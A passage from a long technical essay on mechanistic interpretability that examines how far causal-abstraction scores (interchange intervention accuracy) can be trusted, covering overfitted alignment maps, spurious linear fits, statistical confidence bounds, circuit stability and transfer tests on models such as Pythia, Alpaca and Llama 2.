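| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | yes |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | no |

We assign the first coordinate to V and leave the second unassigned. Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can find V by looking up the first coordinate in the table.

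Suppose we patch V from (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0). The first coordinate comes from the source and the second from the base, which gives (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it stands for. The algorithm returns true when x₁ = 1 and V = "no", so we choose (5, 5), from which the network outputs 8.5, which also means true. There are twelve such mixed pairs. The algorithm returns true for three and false for nine, and we give each pair its own hidden state with the matching output. The explanation is then exact on every input and every swap.

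A rotation couldn't do this. On the swap from (0, 0) into (1, 0), a rotation can produce an h₁ + h₂ of at most about 1.21, below the threshold of 1.5.

The general proof applies the same construction layer by layer to an infinite list of inputs. There are more real numbers than inputs, so each coordinate can hold a different number for every state that the inputs produce. If some activations clearly lead to a given answer, so do all the activations in a small region around them, so there are always unused states that the map can assign to the mixed ones. The left-over neuron in each layer carries the values of earlier variables forward.

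In the example, the fit between the algorithm and the network comes entirely from the map. We could choose a hidden state for (1, 3) only because we had already run the algorithm and knew how the network would respond to any activations we picked. Sutter and colleagues note that their construction requires the same perfect information and call it "a form of extreme overfitting".

If we take the inputs to be all possible texts, the map in the theorem is exact on all of them, so no new text could reveal an error. But researchers have to fit a map to a sample, and the theorem doesn't imply that gradient descent will find a good map from limited data, or that a map that fits the sample will fit anything else. For example, the first three inputs in the table produce six mixed pairs, and adding (1, 1) creates six more. Countless invertible maps agree on the first six pairs but disagree on the rest,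 and fitting only the first six gives us no reason to prefer the maps that get the rest right. Only experiments can show whether learned maps fit the sample but fail on other inputs.

### Maps fitted to small networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of map. The objects were vectors of four random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and got over 99% of ordinary inputs right. For the simplest kind of map, they left the activations unchanged and searched for the best groups of neurons. The second kind was linear, essentially a rotation, and the third was a reversible network, or RevNet, with ten layers. Each step of a RevNet computes a learned function of one half of a vector and adds the result to the other half, so subtracting that result undoes the step. They trained the maps on 1.28 million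 interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 others.

The linear maps reproduced the earlier result that, for the algorithms that store one or both comparisons, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first. With the RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The drop with linear maps suggests that the network compares the objects early and has merged the results by the third layer, but the RevNet scores give no such evidence.

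The researchers then fitted maps to untrained networks with random weights. With the most flexible map, the best of five runs reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Simpler maps reached high scores only as training progressed.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained networks, because they can't solve the task. A high IIA also doesn't make the algorithm an abstraction of them. Without interventions, the networks often give wrong answers, which is enough to reject these explanations, but IIA doesn't reveal this when the source and base inputs nearly always differ.

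Memorizing cases can't explain why the maps worked on the test interventions, because the objects were random vectors and nearly all of those in the test were new. The network's design suggests another explanation. Its first-layer activations are the 16 input numbers multiplied by a random 16-by-16 matrix, which is almost always invertible, so the map receives all the information in the input. A flexible map can learn to compare the objects itself and then choose activations that push the random network toward the right answer. Such a map would pass a test on new objects even though the map, not the network, computes the rule.

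### Fitting the wrong algorithm to an accurate network

When a network solves a task, its ordinary accuracy doesn't show which of two correct algorithms it uses. Sutter and colleagues studied such a case with three pairs of vectors. The answer is true if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third both match. One algorithm stores whether each of these two conditions holds and joins the results with "or". By the distributive law, another algorithm can get the same answer by storing whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other two does, then joining those results with "and".

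The researchers trained one network to use the "or" algorithm and another to use the "and" algorithm. For each, they kept the groups of neurons fixed and adjusted the network's weights until swaps in the second layer had the effects that its algorithm predicts. With linear maps, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in the second layer, while the other algorithm reached an IIA of only about 0.75 in the "or" network and 0.65 in the "and" network. With a RevNet, the gap almost vanished in the "or" network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the "and" network.

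These experiments again measure IIA on interventions that the map wasn't fitted to, with new random vectors as the objects. A flexible map can therefore fit an algorithm to an accurate network that was trained to use a different one, and the fit can still hold on new inputs of the same kind. Training a network to use one algorithm doesn't guarantee that it contains no trace of the other, but such traces would explain the RevNet's success only if both networks contained a complete second algorithm.

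In networks that had learned this task in the ordinary way, one-layer RevNets never fitted the "and" algorithm perfectly in the second layer, however wide the researchers made them. But ten-layer RevNets fitted both algorithms almost perfectly everywhere.

### An algorithm that the maps could not fit

In the equality network, one algorithm fit poorly with all three kinds of map. It copies the first object into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other three objects. Its IIA stayed near 50%, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

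To find out why, Sutter and colleagues checked how well the RevNet fitted its training data. On the full set of 1.28 million interventions, its score never rose above 0.55. When they cut the set to 1,000, its score rose above 0.99. Apparently, a RevNet of this size could memorize 1,000 interventions but could not memorize the full set or find a rule that covered it.

The activations still held a trace of the first object, since no two inputs produced the same activations, but the trace was very faint. In a large sample of raw inputs, the closest two that agreed on both comparisons were 0.085 apart, and the closest two that disagreed on at least one were 0.16 apart. In the third layer, the smallest distances were 0.00033 and 0.015, so the ratio between them had grown from about 2 to about 45. The network had squeezed together inputs that it needs to treat the same way, and a map that recovers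 the first object has to separate them again.

Multi-layered reversible networks learned maps with near-perfect scores for the algorithms that store comparisons. In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues remark that even these networks couldn't learn the maps that exist according to the theorem, but this is true only of the first-object algorithm.

### Language models that cannot do the task

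The sentence about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary", belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A text introduces two people, and then one of them gives something to the other. In one example from Sutter and colleagues, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana".

The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the answer is the second name; otherwise, it is the first. Patching in this variable's value from a text where the first-named person is the giver changes the algorithm's answer for Juana and Kristi from "Juana" to "Kristi". The answer is always one of the two names in the base text, so guessing between them is right about half the time.

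The researchers tested four models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with public snapshots from throughout training. Only the two largest learn the task. For each map, the researchers made two passes over a million interventions. With a RevNet at the middle layer, IIA was near perfect for all four untrained models, but lower for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters. Judged by IIA alone, these two models implemented the algorithm better before training than after. The researchers suspect that the small models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for a map to extract.

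Snapshots of the largest model during training also showed that IIA can be high when the model cannot do the task. The model began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the one with random weights. Shallower RevNets reached perfect scores only later in training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy but sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

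Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear maps here, but say they can't formally justify this. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. If they allow any map, they can fit almost anything and have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had faced the same choice with probes, because a complex enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. They proposed several remedies, such as measuring how much a probe can memorize, but never settled the question.

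### The test with new names

For the main IOI experiments, the researchers made sure that no text appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same names could appear in both. In an appendix, they report a further experiment on the 410-million-parameter model in which the two sets shared no names.

For the untrained model, they could no longer find a map that worked on the test set, even with a RevNet. For the trained model, the RevNet still gave perfect IIA, and the linear map gave fairly high IIA.

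A plausible reason for the difference is that a random network has no systematic link between reading a name and producing it. The activations that "Kristi" causes as an input are unrelated to those that make "Kristi" a likely output. A map for such a network has to learn this link separately for each name, and it can't do so for names missing from its data. A trained model already has the link in its weights, for new names as well as old ones, so the map only has to redirect it.

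With disjoint names, the learned map transferred perfectly in the trained model and failed to generalize only in the untrained one. The appendix makes this distinction, but the main text of the paper says only that the map fails to generalize and gets a low IIA on the test set. A reader of the main text could easily conclude that flexible maps don't transfer to new names.

The experiment covered only one model size, one layer and one kind of change, since the texts were otherwise of the same type. The failure on the untrained model doesn't prove that no transferable map exists. Even with shared names, the researchers failed to find a good map for one of five versions of this model trained from different random seeds, which they attributed to poor training of the map. Fitting such maps can be erratic, as with the smallest untrained model, where the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and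 6,000 and then suddenly dropped.

The success on the trained model is harder to interpret. It shows that the map didn't depend on a list of names. But the researchers didn't fit a rival algorithm under the same conditions, and in the experiment with three pairs of vectors, a RevNet let both the right and the wrong algorithm succeed on new objects. The linear map's fairly high score is better evidence that the trained model itself tracks who is giving, because a linear map is less able to compute this on its own.

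Sutter and colleagues also list ordinary generalization as an open question. Their theorem describes an overfitted map, and they don't know why the maps they trained worked on held-out data.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades earlier. According to a simple theory, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair the states it passes through with the states of the computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that this theory makes implementation trivial, because even a rock passes through a series of physical states, and we can label them with the successive states of any program. John Searle made a similar argument about a wall in 1992.

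In an influential reply to Putnam, David Chalmers required a system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and depend on one another in the same way, including in situations that never arise. A rock with labels attached fails this test. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal abstraction is still vulnerable to Putnam's argument, even though interchange interventions check for this kind of dependence. They read the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, since every algorithm still qualifies when the causal requirements are imposed.

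They consider excluding the strange maps by allowing only a narrow class of maps, requiring the variables to be natural in some deeper sense, or requiring independent grounds for saying what each variable represents. But they think any such rule would need support from outside the interventionist theory of explanation they favor. On that theory, a causal explanation tells us what would happen if we changed something. The strange maps fully meet this standard, because they specify, for every change to a variable of the algorithm, a change to the network with the matching effect, and one can change each variable without disturbing the others.

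Geiger and colleagues therefore accept these maps as implementations in a minimal sense. They even suggest that the proof can be read as a recipe for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm, though they grant that this might not always be feasible. The recipe would be of little use in the AND example, because to make the network respond correctly to a change in V, we first had to work out the correct response for each pair of inputs and write it into the map.

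*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match under interventions also does not determine where the network represents each variable. An invertible change of coordinates turns the network into an equivalent causal model, and any abstraction of the original carries over to the new model.

According to Geiger and colleagues, the strange maps lack explanatory value. An explanation can predict behavior on new inputs only if the system applies the same algorithm to those inputs by itself. Geiger and colleagues think this is unlikely if the variables are foreign to the way the system works.

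The test with new names supports them, because the map for the untrained model was foreign in this sense and failed. The equality experiment is harder for them to explain. An untrained network has no native variable for whether two objects match, yet the best map got over 80% of swaps between new objects right. If the map had learned the comparison itself, then success on new inputs is evidence about the network only when the map is too simple to learn such a comparison.

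### Spurious fits with linear maps

Linear maps can't fit every algorithm to every network, but they can still produce misleading fits. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues prove that if two classes of inputs are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can link a direction that separates them to one that steers the output, even if the network never connects the two directions.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. On the separating direction, one class has values from 1 to 1.2 and the other from −1.2 to −1. On the steering direction, all inputs start between −0.6 and −0.5. Values below −0.1 give one answer, and values above 0.1 give the other. The map shifts the steering value by c times the difference between source and base on the separating direction. A swap between classes shifts it by at least 2c. This shift must exceed 0.7, the distance from −0.6 to 0.1, to change the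 answer for every input, so c must be greater than 0.35. A swap within a class shifts the steering value by at most 0.2c. This shift must stay below 0.4, the distance from −0.5 to −0.1, to keep the answer the same, so c must be less than 2. Any c between 0.35 and 2 meets both conditions.

The theorem's condition on separation states that such a c exists:

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

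Here ε_gap is the smallest distance from any input to the steering threshold (0.4), ε_spread is the largest difference within a class (0.2), and ε_max is the largest absolute starting value on the steering direction (0.6). The two thresholds are δ_steer (0.1) and δ_disc (1). The left side comes to 2 and the right side to 0.35. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

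They also tried the gender and verb example on a real model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia, with the same kind of map they used for the carry variable in Llama. On held-out sentences, patching the supposed gender variable strongly shifted the model's choice of verb, more than with a rotation alone. In another task, they used a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, to steer its apparent sentiment. They also found the gender example in other models and think such features are probably common.

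Researchers disagree about whether every map of this sort is unfaithful. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a special case, which they called an interpretability illusion, in which the separating direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is inactive on ordinary inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using such a direction doesn't make a map wrong. Sutter and colleagues instead base their case on the two directions operating independently in the network. They acknowledge that independence is hard to define for a deep network, and offer only conditions that they think are normally sufficient. One is that the two features are unrelated in the training data, as with the gender of an English subject and the number of its verb.

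## What does a held-out score guarantee?

Researchers usually check whether a map has overfitted by testing it on interventions they did not use to fit it. Suppose an explanation gets an IIA of 95% on such a test. This is an average over the interventions they ran, but they want to know the average over a much larger collection, most of which nobody will run. To calculate how far apart the two averages are likely to be, they must first specify the larger collection and how they selected the test interventions from it.

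### Sampling error

Geiger and colleagues formally define IIA as an expected value over a probability distribution of interventions that the researcher chooses. For swaps with one source, the researcher chooses how to draw the base input, the source input and the variable. Let θ be the probability that the network and the algorithm agree after a swap drawn in this way. A test draws n swaps, and the share on which the two agree is an estimate of θ.

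If the draws are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|measured IIA − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the equality network on 10,000 interventions. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence, the bound is √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the measured score is 95%, the 95% confidence interval for θ is 93.6% to 96.4%. The inequality needs no assumptions about the network or the map.

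The guarantee does need independent draws, which is easy to overlook with interchange interventions. A researcher with only 100 inputs can pair each with the other 99 to get 9,900 interventions, almost as many as before. But these are not independent, because each input takes part in 198 of them. Suppose the explanation fails whenever the base input is of a certain kind, which makes up 10% of the population. The measured score is then the share of the 100 inputs that are not of this kind. Its standard deviation across sets of 100 inputs is 3 percentage points, ten times as large as with 9,900 independent draws.

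The researcher can get a bound for this case by dividing the 100 inputs into 50 pairs that have no input in common, so that the results for the pairs are independent. Averaging over every way of dividing the inputs gives the average over all pairs, so the bound for 50 independent draws also holds for the full 9,900. That bound is √(3.69/100) = 0.19, or about 19 points. The actual error is usually smaller, but running more swaps among the same 100 inputs can't improve the guarantee. To get back to 1.4 points, the researcher needs 20,000 different inputs.

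Templates cause the same problem, because ten thousand sentences built from five templates can include many names but very few sentence structures.

### When some inputs are of a new kind

Even a perfectly measured θ describes only the distribution that the test interventions came from. Suppose that 90% of the inputs a network meets in use are familiar and 10% are new, and that we draw base and source independently from this mixture. Both are familiar in 0.9² = 81% of swaps. If the explanation is right in 95% of those, they contribute 0.81 × 0.95, or about 77%, to the overall score. The other 19% of swaps involve at least one new input, and the test included none of them. The overall score could therefore be anywhere from about 77%, if the explanation fails on all of these, to about 96%, if it succeeds on all of them, and testing more familiar swaps wouldn't narrow this range.

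The guarantee gets weaker as each swap involves more inputs. A swap with two sources uses three inputs, so the lower limit falls to 0.9³ × 0.95, or 69%. A 95% score on familiar pairs guarantees an overall score of 90% only if at most 2.7% of inputs are new.

If the new inputs are available, the solution is to include them in the test in the right proportion. If the test and the new inputs contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, weighting the existing results can also work, but it can't help with a kind of input that the test didn't contain.

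### Choosing the map on the test data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to an explanation that the researcher chose before the test. Suppose instead that a researcher tests 20 layers with 500 swaps each and reports the best score. If the true score is 80% in every layer, the measured scores scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. When these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is about 83.3% on average, so the researcher would overstate the score by more than three points and have no basis for preferring that layer.

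One can correct for this by splitting the permitted error probability among the candidates, one of the options that *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists. With 20 layers, each gets δ = 0.05/20, and the bound grows from 6.1 to 8.2 points.

Gradient descent chooses among far more than 20 candidates. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers. If we round each to 10 binary digits, there are 2¹²⁰⁰ possible rotations, and the same correction gives a bound of

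√((1200 ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 640,000 independent fitting examples, as in the original DAS experiment on hierarchical equality, the bound on the gap between the fitting score and the true score is 2.6 points, so the scores that Geiger, Wu and colleagues measured on their fitting data are probably close to the true ones. With 1,000 examples the bound is 65 points, which guarantees almost nothing. Reversible networks have many more parameters, which is how one could memorize 1,000 interventions.

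Fresh data removes the bias, but a researcher who checks the held-out score, tries another layer and checks again has made the held-out set part of the fitting data. It also matters what the researcher holds out. A random split of the 9,900 pairs above would put almost every input on both sides, so a map that had memorized the inputs could still score well on the held-out pairs. In the untrained language model that Sutter and colleagues studied, maps that worked on new texts failed when those texts also contained new names.

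### Testing while watching the score

The 1.4-point bound also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of interventions in advance. In practice, people check the score after 100 interventions, then after 500, and stop when the result looks convincing. Each extra check raises the chance of accepting a poor explanation because its score was high by luck.

Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability. The simplest version divides the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes, giving 6 × 0.05/(π²n²) to sample size n. These shares add up to 5%, so the guarantee holds even if a researcher stops at any time for any reason. At 10,000 interventions, this widens the bound from 1.4 to 3.4 points.

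A second version is usually much narrower. Suppose a gambler bets against the claim that the network and the algorithm disagree on 10% of swaps. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and the odds are fair if the claim is true. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so we can reject the claim if the gambler gets there. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row are enough to reach 20 units. The first bets are smaller in practice, and in an experiment with an explanation that never failed, this method needed 64 swaps to certify an IIA of at least 90%, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version.

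The method also lets researchers search for failures. After finding some, they may want to test more swaps like them, but a plain average of the results would then make the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee's procedure draws some swaps from the original distribution and the rest from a distribution aimed at likely failures. It then weights each result by how much more or less likely that swap was under the original distribution than under the sampling actually used. The estimate still refers to the original θ, as long as the researcher chooses how to draw each swap before seeing its result.

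One set of experiments used a network that recognizes handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The explanations were smaller versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. For each pair of images, the test swapped each retained neuron's activation with probability p and compared the smaller version's prediction with the full network's. One smaller version kept the 256 neurons whose activations varied most. At p = 0.1, it agreed with the full network on 99.0% of swaps, and 64 swaps were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. At p = 0.5, it agreed on only 68.9%, and no explanation that left out any neurons could be certified at 90%. The images came from the same distribution in both tests, so the heavier swapping alone caused the drop in agreement.

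A second set used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The explanations were circuits, which are sets of components that are supposed to produce a behavior. Each test ran the model on a corrupted prompt but gave the circuit's components their activations from an intact prompt. The score was the share of the model's normal preference for the correct name that this restored. Five circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads (the components that move information between words) scored between 0.959 and 0.972. With 2,000 tests, the betting method measured these scores to within about 0.005. But a circuit with 3 heads scored higher than one with 7, so even a precise score did little to show which components the behavior needs.

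Asiaee also ran the whole procedure 500 times in each of several settings, including one that checked the interval after every ten samples. The intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level required. A sampler that learned from earlier failures to target likely ones needed more swaps than ordinary random sampling. It needed a median of 118 swaps, compared with 88, to establish that a poor explanation scored below 70%, and 3,800, compared with 1,217, to certify a good explanation at 90%.

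None of the experiments changed the distribution of inputs. The theorems assume that each input is drawn independently from the distribution the researcher declared, and the method adapts only its choice of swap. A certificate for sentences about Anna and Tom therefore doesn't cover sentences with other names. Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem and can't show that an explanation captures the network's causal structure. The parasite features in Pythia, which worked on held-out sentences, could in principle receive a certificate too.

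### Do the scores recognize a wrong explanation?

A precisely measured score is useful only if wrong explanations get low scores. This is hard to check on trained networks, because nobody knows the right explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore compared more than thirty metrics on ten systems whose explanations are known. The systems include simulated gases, logic circuits, an old microprocessor, and a small transformer compiled from a written program. For each one, the researchers built the correct map between the system and its explanation by hand, then broke the system, the explanation or the map in controlled ways. Metrics based on causal abstraction best separated correct explanations from broken ones.

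The researchers also planted six errors that are hard or impossible to see without intervening. IIA found only two of them.

| Planted error | What the system does | What the explanation claims | IIA in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | A resource outside the map also affects the final number of prey | Only the initial numbers of predators and prey matter | Missed |
| Backup path | y is true if m is true, or if exactly one of a and b is | y equals m, and a and b do nothing | Missed |
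| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | Missed |
| False intermediate step | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Found |
| Unreachable values | m is only ever 0 or 2, and y is true if m ≥ 2 | y is true if m ≥ 1 | Found |
| Wrong direction | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | y = 3x + 2 | Missed |

The first three failures follow from how IIA works. It never disturbs parts of the system that the map leaves out, so it can't detect the hidden cause or the backup path. It also compares only outputs. If we swap in m from a run with x = 1, the system computes 2 + 3 = 5, and the explanation computes ⅔ × 3 + 3 = 5. The outputs match after every such swap, even though the system and the explanation compute m differently.

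The results for the last two errors are odd. An interchange intervention should expose the wrong direction, because swapping m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 changes the system's output from 2 to 5 but leaves the explanation's output at 2. A swap between actual inputs can't expose the error about unreachable values, because no input makes m equal to 1. The benchmark's version of IIA must therefore differ from the usual one, which would also find two of the six errors, but a different two.

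The researchers propose a stricter metric, the causal abstraction error (CAE), which detected all six. For each intervention, it measures the distance between the values in the explanation and the translated values in the system, then averages over interventions. It can include intermediate variables and force variables to values that no input produces, and it disturbs the parts that the map leaves out.

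The last feature matters for new inputs because a new input may produce a value that no tested input produces. For example, forcing values in this way would expose the extra neuron we added to the equality network. But such a metric can also reject an explanation because of values that will never occur.

Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the broken explanations. To see what determines this number, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and paired them with an explanation that is wrong only when the first item is the smallest. In a list of length ℓ, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. Detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions, and for a given ℓ, the size of the network made no difference. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of inputs takes a number of interventions proportional to 1/p. If the error affects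 only new inputs, p is zero in any test without them, so adding interventions to that test will not reveal the error.

The benchmark doesn't cover maps learned by gradient descent, and all its correct maps were built by hand. The paper acknowledges that CAE doesn't stop someone from making a map so complicated that it passes. In the main benchmark, the test of parts outside the map applied to only two of the ten systems, because the others had no such parts.

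### Explanations that change with the data

Another approach is to repeat the search on slightly different data and check whether it finds the same explanation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with one billion parameters. They resampled the original dataset with replacement to make 100 new ones, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit using each one. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections.

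The average overlap was higher with newly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). The researchers suggest that the mechanism may be more robust to changes in meaning than to sampling noise. But these numbers are not quite comparable, because resampling with replacement also leaves out over a third of the distinct examples on average, and the paraphrasing covered only two of the three tasks.

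Part of the instability comes from the network. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection varied across inputs, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. The fast approximations used to search for circuits added further noise, and the search settings mattered even more. On a task in which Llama has to name a later year, two settings gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs, so these error rates alone give no reason to prefer one circuit to the other.

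Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They studied one family of search methods and did not test alignment maps, but one could similarly refit a rotation on resampled data and compare the resulting directions.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and guarantees stability. Its method runs a circuit search many times, leaving out each example with probability d on each run. Every run votes on every component. The method includes a component if more than a share τ of the votes favor it, excludes it if more than τ oppose it, and otherwise makes no decision.

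Suppose d = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, and someone changes four examples in the dataset. A run can be affected only if it kept at least one of the four, and the chance that it kept none is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. At most 34% of the votes can therefore change, which leaves more than 55% on the original side. With five changes, the majority is no longer certain. In general, the number of changes r that a decision can survive is the largest whole number with

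dʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

This holds for any four changes, including adding very strange examples. In image recognition experiments, the certified circuits were also up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on shifted images. The theorem doesn't imply this improvement, because it guarantees only that the search will reach the same decision after a few changes, and a search can repeat the same mistake every time. For example, if nearly every photograph of a crocodile also shows water, components that detect water may be among the most stable.

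### Proofs over a region of inputs

A proof can rule out rare failures, which sampling can't do. For example, the algebra for the equality network covered all 1.6 billion inputs made of whole numbers from 0 to 199, so nobody had to run them.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate proofs like this for circuits in networks that classify images. The region is all images within a small distance of some given images. Their method connects two copies of the network to the same input, one complete and one with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the two copies' outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in the region. To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

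The researchers compared these circuits with ones the same search found using sampled inputs instead of proofs. On four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region, compared with 100% of the proved ones. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, compared with 16.5 for the sampled ones. But finding a proved circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

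A second kind of proof comes closer to an interchange intervention. It shows that the circuit still gives nearly the same output when the activations outside it are set to any values that inputs in the region can produce. Circuits found by setting those activations to zero passed this test in 38% to 58% of cases.

These are the only guarantees discussed here that cover inputs nobody sampled. But they only cover how a circuit's outputs compare with the network's, not what the circuit's activations represent, and Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers can't yet handle the largest models. The regions are also small. They contain slightly altered versions of known images, so a photograph of a new kind of object lies far outside them. For a language model, one could define a similar region around the numbers that encode a sentence, but most points in it wouldn't correspond to any sentence, and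 it might not include the same sentence with one name changed.

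## Do explanations of language models survive new names, wordings and tasks?

Researchers can test transfer by freezing a fitted map and comparing its IIA on the fitting data with its IIA on new inputs. They also need to know how often the model answers the new inputs correctly without any intervention.

Suppose IIA falls from 93% to 70%. If the model's own accuracy has also fallen, from 95% to 70%, the algorithm may still describe how the model gets its right answers, since an algorithm that is always right can't match a model that is often wrong. But if the model's accuracy is still 95%, the model is getting right answers in a way that the explanation misses. Only the second kind of drop clearly counts against the explanation, and only some studies report enough to identify it.

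### Price tags in Alpaca

Researchers began running such tests on large language models in 2023. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA with seven billion parameters. Each prompt gives a price range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and then an amount, such as 3.50 dollars. The model should answer yes if the amount is within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca answers 85% of these prompts correctly.

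The researchers compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The first stores whether the amount is above the lower limit and checks the upper limit at the end. The second stores both comparisons, the third stores the midpoint of the price range, and the fourth stores the whole range. The researchers fitted these algorithms with a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. The best IIA was 0.90 with one stored comparison and 0.86 with two. The midpoint and the range reached only 0.70 and 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

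The researchers then froze the maps for the two successful algorithms and changed the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Algorithm | Alpaca's accuracy, before → after | Best IIA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New price range | One comparison | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.94 → 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | Two comparisons | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | Two comparisons | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.86 → 0.83 |

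The new price range tests whether this map found the lower limit given in the prompt or a fixed threshold. The researchers fitted the map only on prompts with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, where "above the lower limit" and "above 5.49" mean the same thing. They tested it on the range 2.51 to 5.51, where 4 dollars is above the lower limit but not above 5.49. A map that had found a fixed threshold would have failed on such amounts.

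When the answer words were "True" and "False", most of the map still worked, but IIA fell in the last few layers at the end of the prompt. This makes sense if the model compares prices the same way for both wordings and prepares a particular answer word only near the end.

Each score in the table is the highest across all the layers and prompt positions the researchers tried, so a map could work in one place before the change and in another after it. Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing the scores at all locations with those from the main experiment. The correlation was 0.94 for the new price range, 0.99 for the irrelevant text and 0.87 for the new answer words, so the locations where the map worked changed little.

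As a control, they fitted maps to the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights. IIA reached at most 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. On the changed prompts it fell to 0%, much as the maps for an untrained Pythia model failed on new names. The researchers could also find directions that made the random model favor the words "dog" and "give". These accidental fits failed the transfer test. It's less clear whether a wrong algorithm would also fail it in a trained model, because the published table gives transfer scores only for the two algorithms that had fitted well.

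A fall in the model's accuracy is hard to interpret because the model may still be using the same mechanism. In another experiment, the algorithm with two comparisons still had an IIA of 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right output.

### Unseen cities, laureates and verbs

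A price comparison has two possible results, but language models also store facts that can take hundreds of values. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested maps for such facts in Llama 2, a later Meta model, again with seven billion parameters. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

For example, if a map for a city's continent is correct, patching the continent variable from a sentence about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of" should make the model answer "Asia". The same patch in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". Huang and colleagues measure how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, and average the two rates.

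One data split pairs new entities with familiar sentence templates, and the other pairs familiar entities with new templates. Both include only entities and templates that the model handles well, with an average accuracy of 94% to 97%, so the model's own mistakes can explain few of the failures.

The best method was a version of DAS that trains for both requirements at once. It averaged 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new templates, compared with 56.5% and 57.3% for ordinary DAS. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time, averaged 48.6% and 46.8%. Replacing the whole activation vector gives about 40%. Scores differ widely between facts, as these results for the best method show.

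| Fact | Intended change, new entities | Intended change, new templates | Other facts unchanged, new entities | Other facts unchanged, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
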